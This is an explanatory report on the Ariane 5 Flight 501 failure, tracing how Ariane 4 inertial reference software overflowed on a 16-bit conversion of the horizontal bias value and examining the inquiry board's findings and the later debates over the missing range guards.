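# Ariane 5 Flight 501 and the reuse of software outside its validated operating envelope

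## What happened to Ariane 5 Flight 501?

Flight 501 was the first flight of Ariane 5, a heavy rocket that the European Space Agency (ESA) had developed to launch satellites. It took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and flew normally for about half a minute. Then both units that measured the rocket's attitude and motion shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The steering computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sideways into the airflow, broke up and exploded about 4 km above the ground.

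The fault was in the software. According to the official inquiry's public report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the measuring units ran practically the same program as on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4, where no such failure had occurred. Ariane 5 climbed along a different path, which made a number in the program grow too large for its storage space. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions and inputs for which someone has shown that it works. Flight 501 took the program outside that envelope, and nobody had tested the program on the new flight path beforehand.

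### The rocket and its payload

ESA delegated management of the Ariane 5 programme to CNES, the French space agency, and Arianespace, a French-led company, was to sell the launches. ESA's *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation of Europe's new launcher* (1996), a statement from the day of the failure, describes the rocket as an entirely new design with engines ten times as powerful as those of the Ariane 4 series. Its central stage burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen in a single large engine, the Vulcain, and had a solid-fuel booster on either side.

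Ariane 5's commercial aim was to launch two three-ton communications satellites at a time, very reliably. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ariane Explosion Blows Up More Than a New Rocket* gives a design reliability of 98.5 percent, or about one failure in 70 launches, compared with about one in 20 for Ariane 4. *The fiery death of Ariane 5* (1996), the astronomer Paul Murdin's eyewitness account of the launch, explains that this reliability goal dated from an early plan to fly astronauts on the rocket.

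Flight 501 carried all four of ESA's Cluster satellites, which were identical and designed to study the magnetosphere, the region of space dominated by the Earth's magnetic field. Each carried 11 experiments, according to the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *The Aborted Launch of Cluster I*. Nobody can tell from a single satellite's data whether conditions changed around it or it flew from one region into another. *Cluster's last stand?* (Lockwood, 1997) explains that two satellites give the speed of a moving structure only along the line that joins them. Measuring its speed in all three dimensions requires three independent lines, and therefore four satellites, so the science depended on having the full set.

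Putting it on an untried rocket saved money. The Ariane development programme paid for the launch, and without that, Murdin writes, Cluster would have been too expensive. The scientists knew they were taking a risk. First flights often fail, and the Christian Science Monitor recalled that the American Atlas had failed on seven of its first ten. (ESA later built a replacement set, Cluster II, which Russian rockets launched in 2000.)

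### What the failure cost

Published figures for the loss differ widely, mostly because they include different things. Two recur often in writing about the software. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay to the programme (Le Lann, 1996, *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, refer to a "$500-million software error", an amount they take from media reports.

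The lower figure looks like the cost of getting the rocket programme running again. That autumn, ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the financial impact of the failure, through to the end of the rocket's qualification, at 288 million ECU, the accounting currency that preceded the euro. At the rate of the time, roughly 6.5 francs to the ECU, that is just under 1.9 billion francs. Le Lann does not break down his figure, so linking it to ESA's estimate is an inference, but the two amounts are close. Furniss, reporting for the trade weekly Flight International that autumn, also wrote that the failure would cost ESA over $360 million. By December, ESA's estimate had risen to 313 million ECU, according to its report on a council meeting (ESA, 1996).

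The press, by contrast, gave $500 million as the value of the satellites. Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* gave that figure for the Cluster mission, as did a Financial Times item about "four uninsured satellites", which an engineer passed on to an internet discussion group (Garlington (1996), in *Re: Ariane 5 failure*). The figure is plausible, since Credland and Schmidt report in *The Resurrection of the Cluster Scientific Mission* that rebuilding all four satellites to the original design would have cost 351 million accounting units, or roughly $450 million.

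Higher totals include the rocket itself. *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work* (Wilkie, 1996) put the rocket and payload together at around £500 million, or about $760 million at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the article. McMaster University's *The Ariane 5 explosion* gives 1,200 million German marks for the same two items, or a little under $800 million. The $370 million and $500 million figures therefore cover separate losses, and neither includes the destroyed rocket itself.

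### How the rocket steered

A rocket steers by swivelling its engine nozzles. Murdin compares this to an outboard motor on a boat, where the thrust pushes the back end sideways and the front end comes round. To steer, the rocket needs continuous measurements of its attitude (the direction it points) and its motion.

On Ariane 5 that measurement came from the inertial reference system (SRI, from its French initials). Inside each SRI, laser gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration. Both are fixed to the unit, so they turn with the rocket, and the SRI's computer calculates angles and velocities from their readings. Because the computer can only add up changes from a known starting point, a routine called the alignment function finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation while the rocket is still on the pad.

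The SRI sends the data over a databus, a shared communication line, to the on-board computer (OBC), which runs the flight program. The OBC compares the measured flight with the intended one and sends commands to valves and hydraulic actuators, which move the nozzles of the two boosters and the Vulcain.

Everything in this chain depends on the SRI, so Ariane 5 carried two, along with two OBCs. Both SRIs ran throughout the flight. Data from the active one steered the rocket, while the other was in hot standby, doing the same work and ready to take over at once. If the OBC detected that the active SRI had failed, it switched to the backup, provided the backup was still working. Lions notes that the two units had identical hardware and software. This kind of redundancy protects well against a component wearing out or breaking in one unit, but not against a fault in the program, since both units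 run the same program on nearly the same measurements.

The fault on Flight 501 involved the way computers store numbers. A 16-bit signed integer is a whole number, positive or negative, stored in 16 binary digits. Those digits can form 65,536 patterns, which represent the whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so the format cannot hold a value such as 40,000. A 64-bit floating-point number works more like scientific notation, with some digits for the leading figures and some for the scale, so it can hold fractions and much larger values. Programs often convert numbers from the 64-bit format to the 16-bit one, which is harmless as long as the value is within the smaller range.

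When the value does not fit, the processor raises an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation normally. Programmers can write instructions to handle the exception, for example by substituting the largest permitted value and letting the program continue. If they have written none, the processor follows the general rule that the designers chose for the whole system. In the SRI, that rule was to shut the processor down.

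The exception on Flight 501 was an Operand Error, which occurred when the SRI software converted a value called horizontal bias (BH) from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. BH is an internal result of the alignment function and is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The upper limit of the operating envelope for this conversion was 32,767.

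### The flight

The countdown ran smoothly until seven minutes before ignition, when controllers put it on hold because of poor visibility. It resumed once the air cleared. Engineers time the launch events from H0, the command that starts the Vulcain's ignition, which came at 09:33:59 local time. The times below come from Lions, except for lift-off, which is from ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), and the start of guidance, which is from *Ariane-5*, a technical review by ESA staff members de Dalmau and Gigou.

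- H0 − 3 s: Both SRIs enter flight mode. The alignment function does not stop here. It will run for another 50 seconds, although its results mean nothing once the rocket has left the pad.
- H0 + 7.5 s: The solid boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off.
- H0 + 25.7 s: The rocket reaches a set speed and the guidance function switches on. The climb is slightly slower than predicted but within specification.
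- H0 + 36.7 s: SRI 1, the backup, stops. BH has passed the 16-bit limit. The rocket is about 3,500 m up and moving at about 0.7 times the speed of sound.
- About 0.05 s later: SRI 2, the active unit, stops for the same reason. It now sends a diagnostic bit pattern over the databus, and the OBC processes this as flight data.
- H0 + 37 s to H0 + 39 s: On the OBC's commands the booster nozzles swing to their limit, and the Vulcain's nozzle follows a moment later. The rocket slews round until its angle of attack, the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air, exceeds 20 degrees.
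- About H0 + 39 s: Aerodynamic loads tear the boosters away from the central stage. The rupture of the links between them triggers the self-destruct system, which destroys the rocket at an altitude of about 4 km, 1 km from the pad.

A small movement of the nozzles was enough to break up the rocket. The booster nozzles could turn at most 6 degrees, according to an earlier report by Furniss for Flight International. Murdin compares a rocket to a drinking straw, which is strong along its length and weak against a push from the side.

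The part that failed was one of the few on Ariane 5 that had flown before. The new parts had worked well until then. De Dalmau and Gigou report that the boosters worked normally for 37 seconds and the main stage for 38, and that the few other anomalies in the flight data required no important design changes.

Accounts disagree on who or what destroyed the rocket. In a photo caption, ESA (2023) attributes the destruction to range safety officers, who can blow up a rocket that strays. Lions states clearly that the destruction was automatic. According to Murdin, the safety officer did send a destruct command by hand, so close to the automatic explosion that he believed he had caused it, and ESA at first announced that he had. This probably explains the disagreement.

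A more persistent mistake is to treat times measured from H0 as times measured from lift-off. Le Lann writes that the rocket disintegrated 39 seconds after lift-off, Lockwood that it self-destructed 39 seconds into its flight, and Jézéquel and Meyer that it crashed about 40 seconds after takeoff. It broke up about 31 or 32 seconds after lift-off. The same mistake appears on one of ESA's own pages, a history of Cluster, which says the flight lasted 37 seconds.

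The alignment function was due to stop at H0 + 47 s, and the SRIs failed about ten seconds earlier, at H0 + 36.7 s. Lift-off came seven seconds after H0, so measuring the 36.7 seconds from lift-off would wrongly shrink the gap to about three seconds and make it seem that the rocket had almost avoided the failure.

### How the inquiry board established the cause

Two days after the launch, ESA announced that the engines had worked correctly and that the investigation was turning to the electrical and software system, where the fault was later found. On 10 June, ESA's *Measures taken after first Ariane-5 test flight* (1996) named an inquiry board that Jean-Marie Luton, the head of ESA, and Alain Bensoussan, the chairman of CNES, had set up. They asked it to find the causes of the failure, judge whether the tests before the flight had been appropriate, and recommend corrections for the fault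 and any other weaknesses in the systems concerned. The board had access to all the industrial teams, documents and hardware it needed.

Jacques-Louis Lions, a mathematician from the French Academy of Sciences, chaired the board. The other eight members came from France, Sweden, Germany, Italy and Britain, and from research institutes, defence agencies, a university and industry. A technical advisory committee assisted them, with one member each from ESA, CNES, Aerospatiale, Matra Marconi Space and the Italian firm BPD. Murdin names Aerospatiale and Matra Marconi as prime contractors for the rocket's control system, so the board drew some of its technical help from organisations whose work it was judging. This does not seem to have softened its findings. Furniss records that after the report came out, Bensoussan said of the CNES-led contractor team, "We are all at fault."

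The board started work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July. It had radar tracks, films and infrared images of the flight, and above all the telemetry, the measurements that the rocket radioed to the ground until H0 + 42 s. Telemetry showed the backup SRI failing, the active SRI failing just after it, and the nozzles swinging over. It could not fully show why, because the rocket was set up to transmit the details of a failure only for whichever SRI failed first. The missing details for SRI 2, the active unit, existed only in the wreckage.

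The wreckage lay across about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. Almost a hundred people, including firemen and soldiers of the Foreign Legion, searched the area over several weeks with helicopters and amphibious vehicles. De Dalmau and Gigou write that the search teams prioritised the parts that mattered for the investigation, including the two SRIs and the on-board computers. A further ESA statement, *Flight 501 failure* (1996), reports that by 14 June the teams had recovered a large part of the equipment bay, and that inspection had revealed a malfunction relating to the inertial platforms.

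Both SRIs were recovered. Before shutting down, each had stored the circumstances of its failure in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Investigators read the memories and could determine precisely what each computer had been doing when it stopped. The board then examined the source code and found it consistent with that record. The code converted BH with no protection against a value that was too large.

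For the last piece of evidence, engineers ran the SRI software on a computer in a simulated environment and fed it the actual trajectory of Flight 501. The simulation reproduced the whole chain of events that had led to the loss of the two units. The memory readouts showed where the program had stopped, but they could not rule out that a disturbance, such as a damaged part or an electrical fault, had corrupted the number first. The simulation showed that the software and the flight path were enough to cause the failure without any such disturbance.

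The board also considered other causes. It ruled out lightning because the electric field at the launch site had been negligible, and it found that noise and vibration had played no part and that the engines had performed within specification. From H0 + 22 s, the hydraulic pressure in the actuators of the Vulcain's nozzle had begun to vary about ten times a second. This was an obvious possible cause, because the rocket was lost through a violent movement of its nozzles. Lions calls the variations significant but not relevant to the failure. De Dalmau and Gigou later attributed them to buffeting, in which the airflow shook the rear of the rocket, and report that tests showed it would not have grown out of control even in extreme cases.

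The board considered its chain of events established "beyond reasonable doubt", and that confidence seems fair. Even Le Lann, who rejects the board's view of what kind of error caused the failure, bases his own analysis on its account of what happened. He had no separate evidence, though, and outsiders can check the board's work only up to a point. The board consulted the telemetry but did not evaluate it independently, and it did not review the whole launcher. It also wrote a second report for restricted circulation, which covers the memory readouts, code examination and simulations in more technical detail. The public report omits the lines of code that failed and the value BH had reached when they did.

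## Why did a calculation meant for the launch pad overflow in flight?

The alignment function, which produced BH, was still running in flight because engineers had set it years earlier to run for a fixed time that suited the countdown of an older rocket. The extra seconds did no harm on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so BH became too large for its 16-bit variable before the function was due to stop.

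### Alignment on a rocket that stands still

Alignment has to find two directions, vertical and north, and vertical is easier. On a motionless rocket, the accelerometers register only the pad's push against gravity, which points straight up. Finding north takes longer because the gyroscopes have to sense the Earth's rotation, which is only about 0.004 degrees a second. Wind and sensor noise easily drown out this signal, so the software has to filter the readings over a long period. A normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more, according to Lions.

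The method depends on the launcher being in a known and fixed position. Since the true horizontal velocity is zero, any horizontal velocity that the software calculates is an error. If the calculated vertical is off by a tenth of a degree, a small part of gravity, about 0.017 metres per second squared, appears as horizontal acceleration. After a minute, the calculated horizontal velocity is about 1 metre per second, although the launcher has not moved. The alignment function uses this false velocity to estimate the tilt, or an offset in one of the accelerometers, and corrects for it.

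BH seems to have been a measure of this kind. Lions describes it as an indicator of alignment precision over time but gives no formula. On the pad, a small value presumably meant good alignment.

Once the rocket moves, the same reasoning gives wrong results. If a rocket gains 1 metre per second of sideways speed every second, a routine that assumes the rocket is stationary will treat this real acceleration as an error, either of nearly 6 degrees in its estimate of the vertical or of a large amount in an accelerometer. Lions notes that alignment in flight treats the launcher's movements as sensor offsets and other sensor characteristics, and calls the function "totally disrupted".

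These false corrections evidently did not reach the steering, because Flight 501 flew normally for 29 seconds with the alignment function running, and Ariane 4 rockets had flown with it too. Le Lann instead writes that the SRI sent BH to the OBC, where it determined the nozzle commands. That conflicts with the board's account, in which BH was internal to the alignment function and the OBC acted on a diagnostic pattern that the SRI sent after it had failed. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ariane 4 flights, because the rockets' nozzles would have followed a meaningless number for the first 40 seconds.

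### Why the function ran for 50 seconds

The alignment calculation's running time came from a problem in the Ariane 4 countdown. The SRI switched to flight mode at −9 seconds, and at −5 seconds the launch sequence started events in the rocket that would take several hours to reset. If controllers held the countdown between those two moments, the rest of the rocket was still ready to launch. But if alignment had ended at −9 seconds, the SRI would have needed a full 45-minute realignment, during which a short launch window could close.

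More than ten years before Flight 501, engineers on the earlier Arianes let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, so that the countdown could restart after a hold without a normal alignment. They based the figure on the time the ground equipment needed to regain full control of the launcher. The Lions report calls such a hold "rather unlikely", and launch teams used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

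When there was no hold, the function simply ran on. Lift-off ended any possibility of a restart, but nothing in the design connected lift-off to the 50-second timer. Ariane 4 could have stopped alignment at lift-off without losing any of the benefit, and Lions questions whether the function should ever have run in flight, even on a rocket that still needed the quick restart. (The board's first recommendation was to switch it off immediately after lift-off.)

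Eachus (2003), in the newsgroup thread *Re: Ariane5 FAQ*, gives a somewhat different history. He says the feature covered launches that controllers aborted within six seconds of engine ignition, and that engineers chose the cut-off partly so that BH could never overflow. The board's version is safer to rely on, because Eachus cites no documents and the board found that nobody had fully analysed the values BH might take after lift-off.

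Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the quick restart. In *Ariane notes*, a mailing-list post, Peter Ladkin (2005) explains that controllers would call off an Ariane 5 launch anyway if something interrupted it that late. The project kept the function for "commonality", so that both rockets would use the same software. Lions presumes that the partners thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. This reasoning was sensible because any change can introduce a new fault, but it assumes that leaving the software alone carries no risk.

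Ladkin drew on a paper that Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board, had presented at a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne in July 2005, according to *The Ariane 5 Failure*, Ladkin's web page of material about the accident. O'Halloran partly defends the project, arguing that when the partners wrote the requirements for the SRI, they may not have been able to foresee that Ariane 5 would have no use for a quick restart, because that depended on later design decisions.

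He also suggests that the faulty calculation may have been obsolete on Ariane 4 as well. The original Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyroscopes. *The Guidance System for Ariane* (1991) describes an inertial platform of that type, which the British firm Ferranti developed in the early 1960s for aircraft and satellite launchers. It sat in four gimbals, pivoted rings that let the platform keep its orientation while the vehicle turned around it. Engineers later replaced the mechanical gyroscopes in the Ariane 4 unit with laser ones, which were less likely to break down, and moved many functions into new software.

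One of those functions was a separate "quick alignment function", which O'Halloran identifies as the source of the fault. In the old unit it was written in assembler, a low-level language tied to a particular processor. The engineers rewrote it in Ada, a language designed for critical systems. Ladkin reports the board's best guess that the process which failed had made sense for mechanical gyroscopes but made little sense for laser ones. If so, the engineers had carried over a requirement from hardware that had since been replaced. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of the account, because it is a guess reported second-hand and does not appear in the board's public report.

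Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) write in *Put it in the contract*, the online version of their article, that resetting the SRI after a hold could take several hours. They seem to have merged two of the board's figures, which were several hours to reset the events that began at −5 seconds and 45 minutes or more to reset the SRI itself.

On Ariane 5, flight mode started at H0 − 3 s, so the 50 seconds ended at H0 + 47 s and the alignment function was due to run for the first 39.5 seconds of flight. When the backup SRI stopped, the function had run for 39.7 seconds and had 10.3 seconds left. Starting flight mode at H0 − 9 s, as on Ariane 4, would not have saved the rocket, because the function would still have run until H0 + 41 s. With the H0 − 3 s start, the function would have had to run for less than about 40 seconds to finish before BH reached the limit.

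### From 64 bits to 16

The conversion that failed had to turn BH into a signed integer of 16 binary digits. The first digit shows the sign, so the largest positive number, 32,767, is a 0 followed by fifteen 1s. Adding one gives a 1 followed by fifteen 0s, but that pattern already stands for −32,768, so the format cannot represent +32,768. A computer that stored the digits anyway would turn +32,768 into −32,768. On Flight 501 the computer raised the Operand Error instead.

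Jézéquel and Meyer wrongly describe the conversion as one from a 64-bit integer to a 16-bit unsigned integer, which should have received only numbers below 2^16, or 65,536. BH was a floating-point number, and it was converted to a signed integer, which can hold positive numbers only half as large as an unsigned one can. Their proposed safeguard, a check written in the programming language Eiffel, repeats the first mistake by declaring horizontal bias as an integer from the start. Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* calls that check "neither correct nor complete". Le Lann describes the conversion correctly.

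The original line of Ada code would settle several smaller questions, but no authentic copy seems to be public. In a newsgroup discussion of Ada, Florian Weimer dismisses the supposed source code in circulation as an obvious fabrication with syntax errors, so reading it line by line would reveal nothing about the SRI.

It is unclear how the computer detected that the number was too large. Samuel Harris, in another newsgroup post, points out that the board's report does not say whether Ada's automatic range check caught it or a check that the programmers had written. The hardware may also have caught it. "Operand Error" is not one of Ada's standard exceptions, and a poster who signs as KK6GM writes that the SRI used a Motorola 68020 processor with a 68882 floating-point chip, which signals "operand error" when, among other things, a number is too large to convert to an integer. This fits the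 board's wording well, but the post gives no source for its claim about the hardware. The outcome is the same in all three cases, since the board established that an exception occurred and stopped the processor.

The unit of BH is also unknown. When the SRIs stopped, the rocket was moving at about 0.7 times the speed of sound, or roughly 230 metres per second at that height, and mostly upward. Even its total speed in centimetres per second, about 23,000, would have fitted into 16 bits, so BH cannot have been horizontal velocity in metres or centimetres per second. Either the software used a finer unit, which would be consistent with Harris's remark that scaled conversions are common in such systems, or BH combined velocity with something else. Nobody can therefore work out Flight 501's horizontal speed from the 16-bit limit of 32,767.

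### How the Ariane 4 margin disappeared

A rocket bound for orbit first climbs almost vertically, then tilts over to gain the very high horizontal velocity a satellite needs to stay in orbit. How quickly it gains that velocity depends on when it tilts and how strong its engines are. Ariane 5 had a high initial acceleration and a different early trajectory from Ariane 4. According to the Lions report, these made its horizontal velocity build up five times faster than Ariane 4's.

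The board found that on Ariane 4, BH could not pass the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, and that there was "an adequate operational margin". The public report does not quantify that margin, but it can be roughly estimated from the fivefold difference and two times. BH passed the limit on Ariane 5 about 30 seconds after lift-off, and the alignment function ran until about 40 seconds after lift-off on both rockets. This estimate is original to this report and does not come from the board.

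Assume that BH started from zero at lift-off and was proportional to horizontal velocity. At any given time, BH on Ariane 4 was then one-fifth of BH on Ariane 5. When Ariane 5 reached 100% of the limit, at 30 seconds, Ariane 4 would have been at 20%. If horizontal velocity grew at a steady rate, Ariane 4's BH would have risen by another third by 40 seconds:

20% × (40 ÷ 30) ≈ 27% of the limit.

A rocket that tilts over gradually gains horizontal speed faster as it goes, so growth with the square of time may be closer to the truth:

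20% × (40 ÷ 30)² ≈ 36% of the limit.

The table gives the estimated value of BH as a percentage of 32,767. The last row for Ariane 5 shows the value BH would have reached if the SRIs had kept working.

| Seconds after lift-off | Ariane 4, steady growth | Ariane 4, growth with square of time | Ariane 5, steady growth | Ariane 5, growth with square of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 33 | 11 |
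| 20 | 13 | 9 | 67 | 44 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 27 | 36 | 133 | 178 |

On these figures, BH could have grown between 2.8 and 3.75 times as fast as it did on Ariane 4 without overflowing. An engineer who looked only at Ariane 4 flights would have had good reason to trust such a substantial margin. On Ariane 5, BH grew five times as fast and overflowed ten seconds before the calculation was due to stop.

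The assumptions are crude, but the result for Ariane 4 does not depend much on the shape of the curve. Even if BH had grown with the cube of time, it would have reached only 47% of the limit. To overflow on Ariane 4 within 40 seconds, it would have had to grow faster than the fifth power of time. Eachus gives some support for the starting value of zero, writing that the software kept resetting BH to zero until launch, though he gives no source for this either. The fivefold difference is a weaker assumption because Lions does not say whether it is an average over the 40 seconds or a comparison at one moment. If the ratio changed during the climb, the percentages would change too.

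The same estimate shows why the mistake about signed and unsigned numbers matters. BH on Flight 501 would have reached between about 44,000 and 58,000 by the time the alignment function stopped. A 16-bit unsigned integer can hold values up to 65,535, so BH would probably have stayed within range if the SRI had used the conversion that Jézéquel and Meyer describe.

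## Why was the conversion left unprotected?

The engineers who designed the SRI software had looked for operations that could overflow, found that the conversion of BH was one, and decided not to protect it. Lions reports that they left it unprotected because the SRI's computer had a workload limit and because further reasoning suggested that BH would stay well within range. It did on Ariane 4. When the partners specified the SRI for Ariane 5, they agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements, so nothing in the specification would have shown that this reasoning was out of date.

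### The 80% workload target

An SRI has to deliver correct measurements on time. Its computer worked on a base period of 1 millisecond. If calculations overrun in a system like this, the steering data arrive late, so designers keep some processor time in reserve for slow cases and later additions. The SRI's target was a maximum workload of 80%, which leaves an average of 0.2 milliseconds free in every millisecond.

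People on the project told the board that this target was why some conversions had no protection. The public report does not include the computer's actual load or the source of the 80% figure. Le Lann asks "Why 80%?" and what the engineers had proved by meeting the target. He expects the answer to concern timeliness, meaning that every task finishes before its deadline.

A load percentage alone cannot guarantee that every task meets its deadline. In one common scheme, the tasks that repeat most often take priority, and n independent tasks are certain to meet their deadlines if the total load is no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1). This limit is 83% for two tasks and 78% for three, and falls towards 69% as the number grows. Under this scheme, a load of 80% is therefore provably safe for two independent tasks but needs further analysis for three or more. Since Lions does not describe how the SRI scheduled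 its work, Le Lann's question remains open.

Le Lann also argues that a check in the OBC would have made up for the missing one in the SRI without adding to the SRI's workload. This seems wrong for BH, because the overflow happened inside the SRI and stopped its processor. The OBC could at best have rejected what the SRI sent afterwards, and it had no good data to use instead.

### Seven variables at risk

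The engineers assessed how vulnerable the unprotected code was by analysing every operation that could raise an exception, particularly conversions from floating-point numbers to integers. They found seven variables that could cause an Operand Error. To meet the workload target, they protected only four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they judged each one to be either physically limited or far from its limit.

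When software moves to a new vehicle, a physical limit is a much safer reason than a safety margin for leaving a conversion unprotected. Latitude cannot exceed 90 degrees on any rocket, but a safety margin depends on the largest value that a particular rocket will produce. The Lions report does not say which reason the engineers applied to BH, but it was almost certainly the margin, because no physical limit keeps a rocket's horizontal velocity as low as Ariane 4's.

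palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, an article on a French community website, reproduces what it presents as the Ada code in question. Before the program converts BV, the vertical counterpart of BH, it compares the value with both 16-bit limits. Anything above 32,767 becomes 32,767, and anything below −32,768 becomes −32,768. The program then converts BH with no comparison at all. A scan that accompanies the article shows the same contrast between two more variables, with one called DON guarded and one called DOE not. This fits the board's remark that comparable variables in the same place in the code had protection.

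The listing is weak evidence because the article gives no source for the scanned page. Weimer dismissed the code in circulation as a fabrication because of its syntax errors. At least one error in the typed copy, a prefix that changes from TDB to TBD, is not in the scan and may be a copying mistake. This weakens Weimer's case for forgery but does not show that the code is genuine.

Colin O'Halloran, the board member whose later account Ladkin drew on, seems to remember the decision differently. A 2020 interview with him on the website Welcome to the Jungle, also titled *The Ariane 5 Failure*, says that the company that wrote the software included a guard, then removed it to reduce the load on the processor. Lions describes engineers adding guards to four variables but doesn't mention them removing any. Both versions could be true if an early draft of the program had guarded everything. Otherwise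 the board's version is safer, since it dates from weeks after the failure, while the interview came 24 years later and is partly in the journalist's words. In both versions, the engineers judged the guard on BH unnecessary.

### What a guard would have done

A guard like the one for BV in the listing would have kept both SRIs running at H0 + 36.7 s. BH would have reached 32,767 and stayed there for the last ten seconds of the alignment function's run. That value would have been wrong, but it had no meaning after lift-off. On the pad, a value stuck at the maximum would still have indicated a bad alignment. The one uncertainty is whether either of the other two unguarded variables would have overflowed during those ten seconds, because Lions does not report what values they reached.

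Another option was to let the conversion fail and handle the exception locally. Jézéquel and Meyer point out that Ada's exception mechanism could have caught this error. The handler could have kept the last valid value of BH, marked the result as invalid, or ended the alignment function. Any of these would have let the SRI continue calculating the rocket's attitude. According to O'Halloran, who examined the source code and the machine code, the overflow only set a flag in the processor. Other code later treated the flag as a sign of broken hardware and sent the diagnostic message, so a guard had to act before that code ran.

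In normal running, a range check costs two comparisons each time the program converts the value. If the processor was a Motorola 68020, as KK6GM writes, those comparisons might have taken about 2 microseconds (an assumed round figure). Even if the program converted BH once every millisecond, the cost would have been

2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% of the processor's time,

or 0.6% for all three unguarded variables. A computer running at 79% could have afforded that, while one already at 80% would have missed its target. Lions gives no estimate of what the three missing guards saved, so nobody can tell from the public report whether the saving mattered.

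Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight-control software for American military aircraft since 1984, has broader objections to checks that run in flight. In *LONG DRAFT*, an early version of his critique of Jézéquel and Meyer, he argues that each addition to a program is another chance to introduce a mistake. His main objection is that it can be very hard to decide what the program should do when a check fails, because some real-time systems can neither ask a human operator nor safely shut down. This is a serious problem for most values in an SRI. If the program capped an attitude angle, for example, the rocket might steer in the wrong direction. BH was a much easier case because nothing in flight depended on it.

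The engineers could also have rescaled the number without using any extra processor time. The final version of Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* explains that airborne systems often scale a floating-point value to fit an integer format, usually because other equipment expects an integer. O'Halloran likewise says that BH went out on a 16-bit bus. In Garlington's made-up example, the software allows for a bias of up to 25 units, which it stores as 32,767, and any higher value causes an error. Ariane 4's bias never exceeds 20 units, which is stored as 26,214.

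If the listing is genuine, the program divided BH by a scaling constant before converting it. Doubling the constant would have halved the stored number, so BH could have reached 65,534 on the old scale without overflowing. That would probably have been enough, since even the higher rough estimate of BH at the end of the alignment function's run was about 58,000. The readings on the pad would have had half the resolution, and any equipment that received them would have needed the new scale too. But to choose the right scale, the engineers had to know how large BH would become, and they needed the trajectory to work that out.

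### The trajectory that the specification left out

The choice not to guard BH was separate from the agreement about the trajectory, although accounts of Flight 501 often merge the two. Engineers chose not to guard BH while designing the software that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 came to share. The agreement, which concerned only Ariane 5, was a joint decision by the partners to leave the rocket's trajectory data out of the SRI's requirements and specification.

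This left the supplier without the information it needed to check BH. Le Lann separates variables that exist only inside a program, whose range the programmer can decide, from those that depend on the outside world. The range of BH depended on how fast the rocket moved sideways, which he calls "pure Physics", so somebody who knew the planned flight had to provide the figures. A programmer who suspected that BH might overflow on Ariane 5 could not have confirmed it from the specification.

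Lions does not explain why the partners left the trajectory out. Garlington infers that they assumed the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different. He also doubts that a reviewer with many other things to check would have spent much time questioning something all the partners had accepted. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither has direct support in the board's report.

The choice to leave BH unguarded and the agreement to omit the trajectory from the specification were dangerous only in combination. A guard on BH would have kept the SRIs running whatever trajectory the rocket flew. If the specification had included the trajectory, the supplier could have worked out that BH would exceed the limit, provided that someone thought to repeat the analysis.

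It would be unfair to blame a single programmer for the missing guard. Lions emphasizes that project partners "at several contractual levels" made that decision together. The four guards were visible in the source code, but the board found no direct reference there to the reason for leaving out the other three. The project had so much documentation that the assumption was effectively, though unintentionally, hidden from outside reviewers.

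Jézéquel and Meyer go further and write that "an obscure part of a mission document" stated that BH had to fit into 16 bits. Garlington replies that the board's wording leaves it unclear whether any document clearly stated this. He also notes that the board was discussing the justification for omitting a guard, not a requirement on the size of BH. The public report supports him on both points. It recommends that the project give justification documents the same attention as code and identify every implicit assumption in the software about the values that equipment supplies.

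### Had anyone proved that BH could not overflow?

Jézéquel and Meyer defend omitting the check. They argue that engineers who have proved a condition cannot happen are entitled not to check for it, because a program that checked for every impossible event would never get any work done. In their view, the analysis of BH was right for Ariane 4 and became wrong only when the trajectory changed.

Engineers can safely omit a check if they have proved it unnecessary. A program that has just confirmed that a number is not zero, for example, gains nothing by checking again before dividing by it. The board's findings suggest that there was no such proof for BH. According to Lions, when the engineers decided against a guard, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values BH might take once the alignment function continued after lift-off. The board also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory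 data, even Ariane 4's, to study the unguarded variables.

So the conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, but the engineers had not established it in the way Jézéquel and Meyer's defence requires. Jézéquel and Meyer's argument about useless checks is also exaggerated in this case, since the analysis had already narrowed the problem to seven variables and only three still lacked a guard.

A proof would have needed to state roughly that BH stays between −32,768 and 32,767 on every trajectory that Ariane 4 may fly, at every moment until the alignment function stops. Because Ariane 4's trajectories would have been an explicit premise, anyone reusing the software on Ariane 5 could have seen that the proof did not cover the new rocket. A general judgement that the margin was large did not show this limit.

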